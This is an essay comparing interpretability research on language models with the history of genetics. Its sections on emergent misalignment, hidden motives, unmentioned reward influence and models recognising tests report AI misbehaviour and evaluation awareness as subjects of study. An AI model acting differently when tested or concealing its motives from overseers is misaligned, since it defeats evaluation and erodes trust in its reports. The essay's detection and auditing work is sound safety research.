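The dates are approximate, especially for the last condition, which is a matter of degree and was the easiest to overlook. The HIV screens showed that researchers using gene silencing in human cells still lacked something they needed, although they had seemed to have everything by about 2004. Zebrafish researchers had a similar experience with morpholinos. In whole mammals, the conditions are still only partly met, because altering every gene and examining the animals takes many laboratories many years.

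Forward geneticists produced much of their most valuable work before all four conditions held. Hartwell's yeast mutants, Brenner's worms and the fly embryo screen all came before anyone had a complete gene list for any of these species or could cheaply alter a chosen gene. These researchers had a trait they could examine in large numbers, and they could tell by crossing whether two mutations were in the same gene. Researchers also found the genes for cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease before the human genome was sequenced.

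The missing conditions mainly slowed forward geneticists down. Finding Tlr4 took 33 years from the first report of LPS-resistant mice, and many zebrafish mutants still had no identified gene a decade after their discovery. But Beutler needed a list of the genes in only one region of the mouse genome, and his team could make that list itself because it had used the trait to locate the region. A reverse geneticist who wanted to survey every mouse gene in 1993 could not narrow the search this way.

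## Whether interpretability can now join the two directions

Interpretability researchers can change any number inside a model, rerun the model within seconds and then undo the change, which Beutler could not do with his mice. But this ability meets only one of the four conditions that allowed geneticists to join their two directions.

### The four conditions in a neural network

Researchers know every weight and neuron in a model, but still dispute whether neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights are the right parts to list. One way to judge a list is to run the model using only the parts on it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons in a small language model's MLP layers with up to 10 million learned features. With the largest set, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The team had left out the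 easiest prompts, so the features would probably do better on ordinary text, but yeast geneticists still had a far more complete list of parts in 1996.

Researchers can easily alter a chosen part of a network, more easily than in any organism, but choosing the right direction to alter is difficult. Suppose a model represents a concept along a direction *u*, and the researchers' estimate *v* has a cosine of 0.8 with it. Removing all activity along *v* still leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the concept's strength along *u*. They could remove the rest by subtracting more of *v*, but this would also shift the model's activity in a direction unrelated to the concept, by 75% of the concept's original strength.

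Behavior is also easy to measure at scale, since a second model can grade thousands of answers. But models may behave differently when they recognize a test, whereas an embryo's cuticle looks the same whether or not a geneticist is examining it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognized the test in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of tests for destructive actions. The figure for real conversations was under 1%. The reliability of the method behind these figures is disputed.

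The link between an alteration and its effect is the weakest of the four. Self-repair can hide an effect, and altering a poorly chosen direction in the model's activations can create a misleading one. Geneticists can check an effect by targeting the same gene with several CRISPR guides, but interpretability researchers rarely have an equivalent. The closest is to find the same concept in several independent ways and check that altering each version has the same effect. Several recent methods combine the behavior-first and component-first approaches, though they vary in how well they establish this link.

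### Tracing one answer back through features

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led a model to one answer. To make one, researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

For a single prompt, the researchers substitute these features for the neurons and add a correction for whatever the features miss. They also hold fixed the pattern of attention, which determines how information moves between words. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original, and the influence of one feature on another becomes simple multiplication:

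influence of *s* on *t* = (activity of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. That feature's total input is the sum of such contributions, so researchers can work backward from the answer to see where each part of it came from. A full graph can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning method typically removes 90% of the features and corrections while losing about 20% of the behavior explained. Hundreds of features and corrections remain, and researchers group them by hand.

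*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also contained a shortcut that skipped the Texas step.

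The team then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This method starts with a forward step, in which the researchers traced an answer to components, and ends with a reverse step, in which they altered those components and observed the answer. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. But their way of altering features guarantees that certain effects inside the network will match the graph, so they gave the most weight to changes in the final answer.

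Lindsey and colleagues found attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The graphs don't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another, and each describes a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold across all prompts, but these were often harder to interpret because of interference between features. An attribution graph is closer to an explanation of one patient's illness than to the general account of a trait's causes that a geneticist would want.

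### The persona feature in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves widely after narrowly bad training, is a broader trait. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in models trained on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues also found it after training on other bad answers, including wrong health advice, and in models without safety training.

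Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe the search as having two steps. In the first, forward step, the team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the features whose activity changed most after the harmful training, much as geneticists sequence a mutant and its parent strain to find the differences. In the second, reverse step, the team steered models with features from this shortlist and measured how often the models misbehaved.

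The "toxic persona" feature stood out in both steps. It was active in every misaligned model the team examined. Adding it made a model misbehave, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced the misbehavior. Sometimes it also signaled that a training procedure was causing misalignment before the team's tests of the model's answers did. Joining the two directions was useful here because a component found through one known failure helped detect another before anyone had seen it, although the new failure was of the same general kind.

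Steering was only practical with the shortlist, because testing each of 30 million features on 100 prompts would take three billion runs, while testing 1,000 features would take 100,000. Narrowing the search for the cholesterol gene to 41 candidates helped Boileau's team in the same way.

OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* complicates the idea of a single switch by identifying features that seem to protect against misbehavior. Strengthening these features helped correct a misaligned model, but many of them had little power to make a model misaligned. Cancer geneticists similarly distinguish genes that drive tumors when overactive from genes that normally prevent them. A search limited to features that had become more active would miss the protective ones.

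Another objection is that researchers may choose the direction only after the training it is meant to explain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment in which removing one direction at every layer cut misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. The researchers had derived that direction by comparing the misaligned model with its original version, so it would capture much of what training had changed. Removing the same direction only from the changes that training had made to the weights left misalignment at 13%. The new weights therefore probably produced most of the misbehavior indirectly, through later layers. A stronger test is to choose the direction before the harmful training, as this paper does, and then check whether training uses it.

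### Reading concepts with the Jacobian lens

An SAE has to learn its list of features. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, takes its list from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how a small change in a middle layer would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. The answer is a table of numbers called a Jacobian, which they average over 1,000 prompts:

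*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer)/∂*h*(middle layer)

The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt. Leaving out a normalization step, the lens then gives each word in the vocabulary a score:

word scores = *WJh*

Here *h* is the activity in the middle layer and *W* is the model's table for turning final activity into words. A high score for a word means that such activity generally makes the model more likely to produce it at some point. The older logit lens leaves out *J*, as if every layer represented words in the same way.

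In one example, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that also needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

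The team also found directions for intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The link between alteration and effect needs independent checks of this kind.

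The lens is useful as a list of parts because every entry has a name, researchers can alter it directly, and anyone studying the same model starts with the same vocabulary. But the lens accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activity at any layer, and it can't directly show a concept that has no single token. Some behavior also bypasses it. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was working on a Spanish passage. When asked for an author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A harmful habit that worked like this might be hard to control through the lens.

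Outside tests have had mixed results. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. Its author considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them. In Anthropic's safety tests, the lens had shown words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for these words sometimes revealed misbehavior. The reviewer points out that the removal may work partly by stopping the model from writing those words, which would affect what it wrote next.

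A commenter on the review tested the lens as a detector of hidden behavior in a smaller model. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method that only counted words, a smaller lead than the commenter had required in advance. *J-Lens*, a report on two versions of GPT-2, found that the new lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and 22 of 23 in the medium one. This may be only because GPT-2, which is much weaker than the models Anthropic studied, has fewer intermediate steps to find.

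In October, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions in a text add very noisy numbers to the average, so the new method groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. It revealed intermediate steps more reliably in Anthropic's tests, though the company presents this result as preliminary.

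### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder can express more than single words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of a model. The first copy describes activations *h* in words, and the second rebuilds them from that description as *ĥ*. Training reduces the average squared error |*h* − *ĥ*|², and the finished autoencoders recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

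The method also has a reverse step, in which researchers can edit the description, rebuild activations from both versions and steer the model with the difference. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but was also told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model accordingly, odd numbers became much more common. Random steering had less effect, so the description had captured something that influenced the model's choice.

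The most convincing cases combine this method with another. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and had relied on its own answer. An attribution graph then showed that this earlier answer had more influence than the calculator's output.

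But nothing in the training error requires a description to be true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raised this worry in general terms, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested it on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before the main training, both copies normally learn from another model's guesses about what the target model is paying attention to. The researchers asked for false statements instead, then trained as usual. Another AI judged whether the resulting claims about the text were true:

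| First lessons | Variation recovered, before and after main training | Claims judged true, before and after main training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 61% → 70% | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 33% → 68% | 0.08% → 0.7% |

An autoencoder whose claims were almost all false rebuilt activations nearly as well as the ordinary one. One reason may be that, for both, the claims usually included the correct last word of the text. Another autoencoder, trained using only the part of each guess that concerned the end of the text, still recovered 67% of the variation.

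Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already acknowledged that descriptions can be invented. Their larger autoencoder, for Opus 4.6, was more accurate, but while about 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details were. They recommend looking for themes that recur at several positions, since recurring claims are more often true, and confirming them by another method. They also showed that signs that the model recognized a test appeared less often in the descriptions when they made tests more realistic or steered the model away from suspecting one.

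These replies answer the charge that the descriptions are empty, but it still isn't safe to trust a single sentence about what a model was thinking. Researchers can't check such a sentence against the text, as they can a claim about what the text is about. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* proposes changing the training reward, but the full paper is still in preparation.

Even unreliable descriptions can help in an audit. Anthropic gave AI agents a model with a hidden motive and no access to its training data. Agents with an autoencoder found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, while agents without one found it in under 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. But the result depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. One trained near the middle of the network produced terms related to the motive, while one trained two-thirds of the way through did not.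 Auditors who don't know what they are looking for wouldn't know which layer to choose.

### Searches by AI agents

Large screens became possible in genetics when researchers could examine thousands of mutants cheaply. AI agents now do some of the equivalent work in both directions. On the component side, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, compared the cost of explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 using different methods. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000, or 13 cents per feature. EleutherAI's method would cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or $1,300 (less than a tenth of a cent per feature) with the open model Llama 3.1. The explanations were similar to those people wrote. Goodfire's agents have since described individual neurons in much larger models.

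Behavioral searches now take little effort as well, as Karvonen and colleagues' prompt-editing agent and Anthropic's review of millions of transcripts showed. Agents also speed up checking new methods. The reviewer of the Jacobian lens reports that a coding agent reproduced the method fairly well from the paper. The team needed only 25 prompts for its main replication, and a rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight processors.

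The tools need very different amounts of compute. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that monitoring a model with the lens adds almost no compute to generating text if the list of words is small. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. It would therefore make sense to search widely with the lens first, then use the autoencoder only on suspicious passages.

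Lower costs don't make the findings more reliable. If a test wrongly flags 1% of features, a survey of 30 million will produce 300,000 false leads. Under the rule geneticists use for genome-wide studies, the significance threshold would be 0.05 divided by 30 million, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. Agents can repeat each test many times, but repetition won't correct an error that affects every run, such as a grader that labels fiction as deception.

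The measured results also cover only parts of what geneticists now do in one experiment. EleutherAI's agents labeled features without altering them, and Wang and colleagues altered a shortlist of features chosen for one kind of misbehavior. In genetics, Replogle and colleagues altered nearly every active gene without choosing one effect to study in advance.

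## How far the comparison with genetics can be trusted

Replogle and colleagues could silence nearly every active gene in a line of human cells because geneticists agree on what counts as a gene and because other human cells carry the same genes. Interpretability researchers have neither advantage, so the evidence from genetics needs some adjusting before it applies to their work.

### Parts that change from model to model

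Related species inherit many of the same genes, which is how a gene that shapes fly embryos led researchers to a human immune receptor. Two networks trained separately have no such shared inheritance. Even with the same design and training text, they start from different random weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in this random start and found that 1–5% of neurons were "universal", meaning that another version had a neuron that was consistently active on the same text.

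The models' output may depend mostly on the neurons they share, even though these are few. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that shared neurons make up nearly 6% of the total late in training, and that removing all the others changed the output very little. It would be surprising if a model could lose about 94% of its neurons and still work almost as before, so other researchers should check this result.

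Learned features vary even within a single model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features each had only 30% of them in common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in one layer of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Across 96 SAEs, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space each time, so the SAEs may have been dividing one real region in different ways.

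Matching is harder across models because their dictionaries have no built-in correspondence (*What, Where, and How*, 2026). Some researchers have proposed that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent convergence in overall structure to the effect of model width and depth on the usual measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after a correction for this effect, models still tended to agree on which items are close neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors are. A concept found in one model therefore probably has some counterpart in another, but researchers have to find that counterpart separately.

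A list of one model's neurons may lose most of its value when the developer replaces the model, which weakens the case for cataloging a model's parts. A list of human genes, by contrast, has stayed useful for more than twenty years. Behavior-first researchers also have to search each new model, but they can look for the same behavior as before, and finding a direction may take only a few prompts.

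Behaviors aren't clean units either. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers made small changes to a task, such as the number of people in a sentence or its syntax, and looked for a circuit for each version. A circuit found on one version often failed to explain the model's behavior on another.

### Access, reactions to tests, and time

Researchers can read and alter every number in a network with almost no effort, which is the strongest reason to expect more from component-first research than from reverse genetics. Some of reverse genetics' worst errors came from poor tools, such as morpholinos that bound to the wrong RNA, so those errors shouldn't count heavily against work on networks.

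Neural networks also have fewer hidden influences, because one part can affect another only through arithmetic that researchers can trace. In Adrian Thompson's evolved chip, by contrast, parts with no connection to the circuit still affected it, apparently through the chip's physics. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* adds that the same circuit worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip.

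Complete access to a network still doesn't guarantee a single explanation of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes tests on a network so small that researchers could list every possible circuit in it. The network had learned XOR, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tried both locating a circuit and then working out what it computed, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. In some cases, these methods couldn't single out one correct explanation.

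Unlike a fly embryo, a model can react to being tested, which counts against behavior-first research. Asking models what they noticed and reading what they volunteer can give opposite impressions of which model notices tests more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the older model.

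Limited time is a reason to favor behavior-first research. Geneticists have had more than a century and are far from finished. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) estimated that studying every human gene sufficiently would take at least five more decades at the pace of the time. Safety researchers may have only a few years, and forward geneticists produced valuable results long before anyone had a full list of genes. But comparing the number of years exaggerates how short of time safety researchers are, because geneticists spent much of that century breeding animals and mapping mutations, which have no slow equivalent in a network.

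### Contrasting prompts as an association study

Searching for a direction with contrasting prompts and running a mutation screen are both trait-first methods, but the search is more like a genome-wide association study. In a mutation screen, researchers alter genes and then look for changed traits, so every mutant is already an experiment. Researchers who subtract one set of average activations from another find activity associated with a property, much as a genome-wide association study finds variants associated with a disease. They don't experiment on the model's internals until they steer it. Andrew Mack and Alex Turner's search for steering directions that change a model's activity the most is closer to a mutation screen, because they altered the model before they knew what they would see.

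Contrasting prompts are better evidence than an association study in one respect. Researchers write the prompts, so they know that something in the prompts caused the difference in activity, whereas geneticists can't assign variants to people. But the activity may just be a by-product of reading the prompt and have no influence on the answer. Geneticists can at least rule out that the disease caused the variant, because a disease can't change the variants a person was born with.

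The result also depends on the comparison group, as it did for the probe that learned to recognize format. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) that a probe for politicians may learn to detect anything political if researchers compare politicians' names only with other people's names. If they compare the names with random words, the probe may learn to detect people in general.

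Unlike a screen, a difference of means also gives no hint of how many causes there are. Suppose half the deceptive answers in a set depend on activity along a direction *u*₁, and the other half on equally strong activity along *u*₂, at right angles to it. The difference of means is then

*v* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2

which has a cosine of only about 0.71 with either cause. Removing all activity along *v* would leave half the strength of each. The researchers would have one direction that partly works, while a geneticist who crossed mutants with two different broken genes would have learned that there were two.

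Donnelly and colleagues provide the best evidence of how far such directions can be trusted. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training made the model much less likely to discuss tests or the symbol in its reasoning. When told in its instructions that it was not being evaluated, the model used the symbol less than 1% of the time. The symbol is therefore a reasonable label for whether the model thought a prompt was a test.

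The team then tried to predict the symbol from the model's earlier activity. At the position where predictions generally worked best, four directions from contrasting prompts had median scores of 0.45 to 0.56, where guessing would score 0.5. Yet on a set of harmful requests, steering the model along one of these directions toward "evaluation" raised its use of the symbol from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering it the other way lowered that to 0.2%.

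The direction could produce the behavior but barely predicted when the model would show it. One likely reason is that the test was explicit in the contrasting prompts, while the model usually had to infer one from the form of a question. Genetic association studies have a related limitation, since they miss genes that matter a great deal but hardly vary between people.

Other tools did only somewhat better. The best probe trained on the original model's written remarks about tests had a median score of 0.66, and the best version of the Jacobian lens scored 0.72. An activation oracle scored 0.63 using the best of 18 methods for reading its answers. With the oracle's special training switched off, that method scored 0.36, but the best of the 18 scored 0.58, so much of the apparent advantage came from choosing the highest-scoring method. These results come from a single model, and its symbol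 mainly tracked test-like questions, not suspicion about why someone was asking.

A direction found by contrasting prompts therefore deserves about as much confidence as a new genetic association. It is a good reason to run an experiment, but any causal claim has to pass the same controls as the shop assistant's deception direction.

Component-first researchers also depend on associations when they label a neuron by reading the text that activates it. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", observes that early definitions implied a search for causes, but that the term had come to cover almost any inspection of a model's internals.

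### What histories of genetics leave out

The best-known screens, like the stories of Toll, PCSK9 and BCL11A, are famous because they worked. A laboratory that spent years studying an uninformative trait would have published little. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* describes a subtler bias, a preference for stories with one or a few protagonists. Geneticists tend to study mutations with large, reliable effects and may not detect the weaker ones. Both biases make forward genetics look better than it was, because its best-known successes are stories of this kind.

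Attention to genes is uneven as well. Stoeger and colleagues found that the 16% of human genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, about five times as many papers per gene as the rest. This attention partly reflects importance, since the most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of it, such as links to human traits in genome-wide studies. But the gap in attention was much larger. Stoeger and colleagues could largely predict how many papers a gene had from properties that affect how easy it is to study, such as its length and how much RNA cells make from it. Adding the number of papers on its counterparts in other species made the prediction almost perfect.

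Genome-wide experiments could have corrected this imbalance, but researchers often ignored the findings. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that little-studied genes often turn up in these experiments, but researchers drop them when they summarize and write up the results. Early in the pandemic, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that genes identified by genome-wide data had received little attention unless they were already well studied. The paper cautioned that follow-up work might still be under way.

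Reverse genetics may therefore seem to have produced few important discoveries partly because its findings received less follow-up. Genes from early fly and worm screens had a head start, and their fame attracted more research to the matching human genes. Stoeger and colleagues didn't compare genes by how researchers had discovered them, so nobody can say how much of forward genetics' lead this extra attention explains. The lead is probably smaller than it appears but still real, because the fly screen's mutants came with clues about function that a list of genes lacked.

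There doesn't seem to be a similar count for interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, warns that the field's narrow scope may produce "cherry-picked" achievements, and lists the focus on one family of models as one reason the field's work is little used outside research. GPT-2, released in 2019, appears often. Researchers used it to study universal neurons and the stability of SAEs, and several teams have tested rival methods on its circuit for sentences about Mary and John. A familiar test case makes methods easier to compare, but a method that suits GPT-2 may look better than it is, and one that needs a more capable model may look worse. This bias affects both directions, and without a count we can't tell which one it favors.

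### A microprocessor and the brain

Neuroscience is another possible comparison. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip in an old Atari game console. Engineers already understood the chip completely, and the researchers could access all 3,510 of its transistors through an accurate simulation. They treated three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as the chip's behaviors.

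"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which researchers removed transistors from a simulated chip one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the others were needed for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that happened to be necessary for one game and not another, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Some transistors also switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five shown in the paper was directly involved in setting that brightness.

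Methods that used the whole chip's activity found some real structure, including the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none revealed that the chip is organized to fetch, decode and carry out instructions. Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data would not be enough to understand a brain.

Jonas and Kording had access to their chip as complete as interpretability researchers have to their models, so their study is a warning to anyone who expects free access to decide the question in favor of component-first research. It also shows that a badly chosen behavior can mislead. They removed transistors and checked whether a game still started, but starting a game uses much of the chip at once, so a failure reveals little about what the missing part does. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been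 repeating one mathematical operation. The fly embryo's cuticle worked so well partly because different broken genes left different patterns in it, whereas a game either started or didn't.

The study is weaker evidence about what is possible. Jonas and Kording deliberately applied common methods in a simple way, and they warned against generalizing too freely from a chip to a brain. A trained network differs from both, so the same caution applies to it. Their most useful suggestion was to test methods on systems whose workings are known, which interpretability researchers now do by planting flaws in models.

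Neuroscience offers a closer comparison, because neuroscientists also study networks that learn. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the two fields exchange methods. But neuroscientists have had mixed results from taking systems apart. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), Bence Ölveczky of Harvard recalls that he could follow signals step by step through the retina and the brain areas that produce a zebra finch's song. When he moved on to the cortex, many complex behaviors were hard to explain this way, and he now thinks neuroscientists may need a different idea of what it means to understand them.

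One difficulty is that a brain may have more than one way to do the same thing. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Teacher and performer*, Ölveczky describes how animals switch between two circuits that solve the same problem, one in the cortex and one below it. Another difficulty is choosing which behavior to study. Rutt's podcast *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience* discusses laboratory tasks that activate an animal's nervous system but no longer have much to do with what the animal does in the wild. Contrived safety tests raise a similar problem for models.

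Language models seem more like the cortex than the retina, since they handle many kinds of tasks with the same machinery. Ölveczky's experience therefore somewhat supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about trying to understand a model by starting from its parts. But neuroscientists can record from only some of a brain's neurons and can't rerun the same moment, so part of their difficulty may come from limits that interpretability researchers don't face.

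Well-designed interventions have also worked in the cortex. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. Evidently, each side could hold the plan and restore it in the other. The researchers learned this because they had competing explanations and chose interventions that would distinguish between them, which Jonas and Kording's one-at-a-time removals were not designed to do.

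Forward geneticists often found which genes a trait depended on, which was easier than explaining how those genes worked together. That explanation took others many more years. If models are like the cortex, behavior-first researchers may find useful directions quickly and still be unable to explain how a model uses them, and a complete list of the model's parts may not help much with that explanation.
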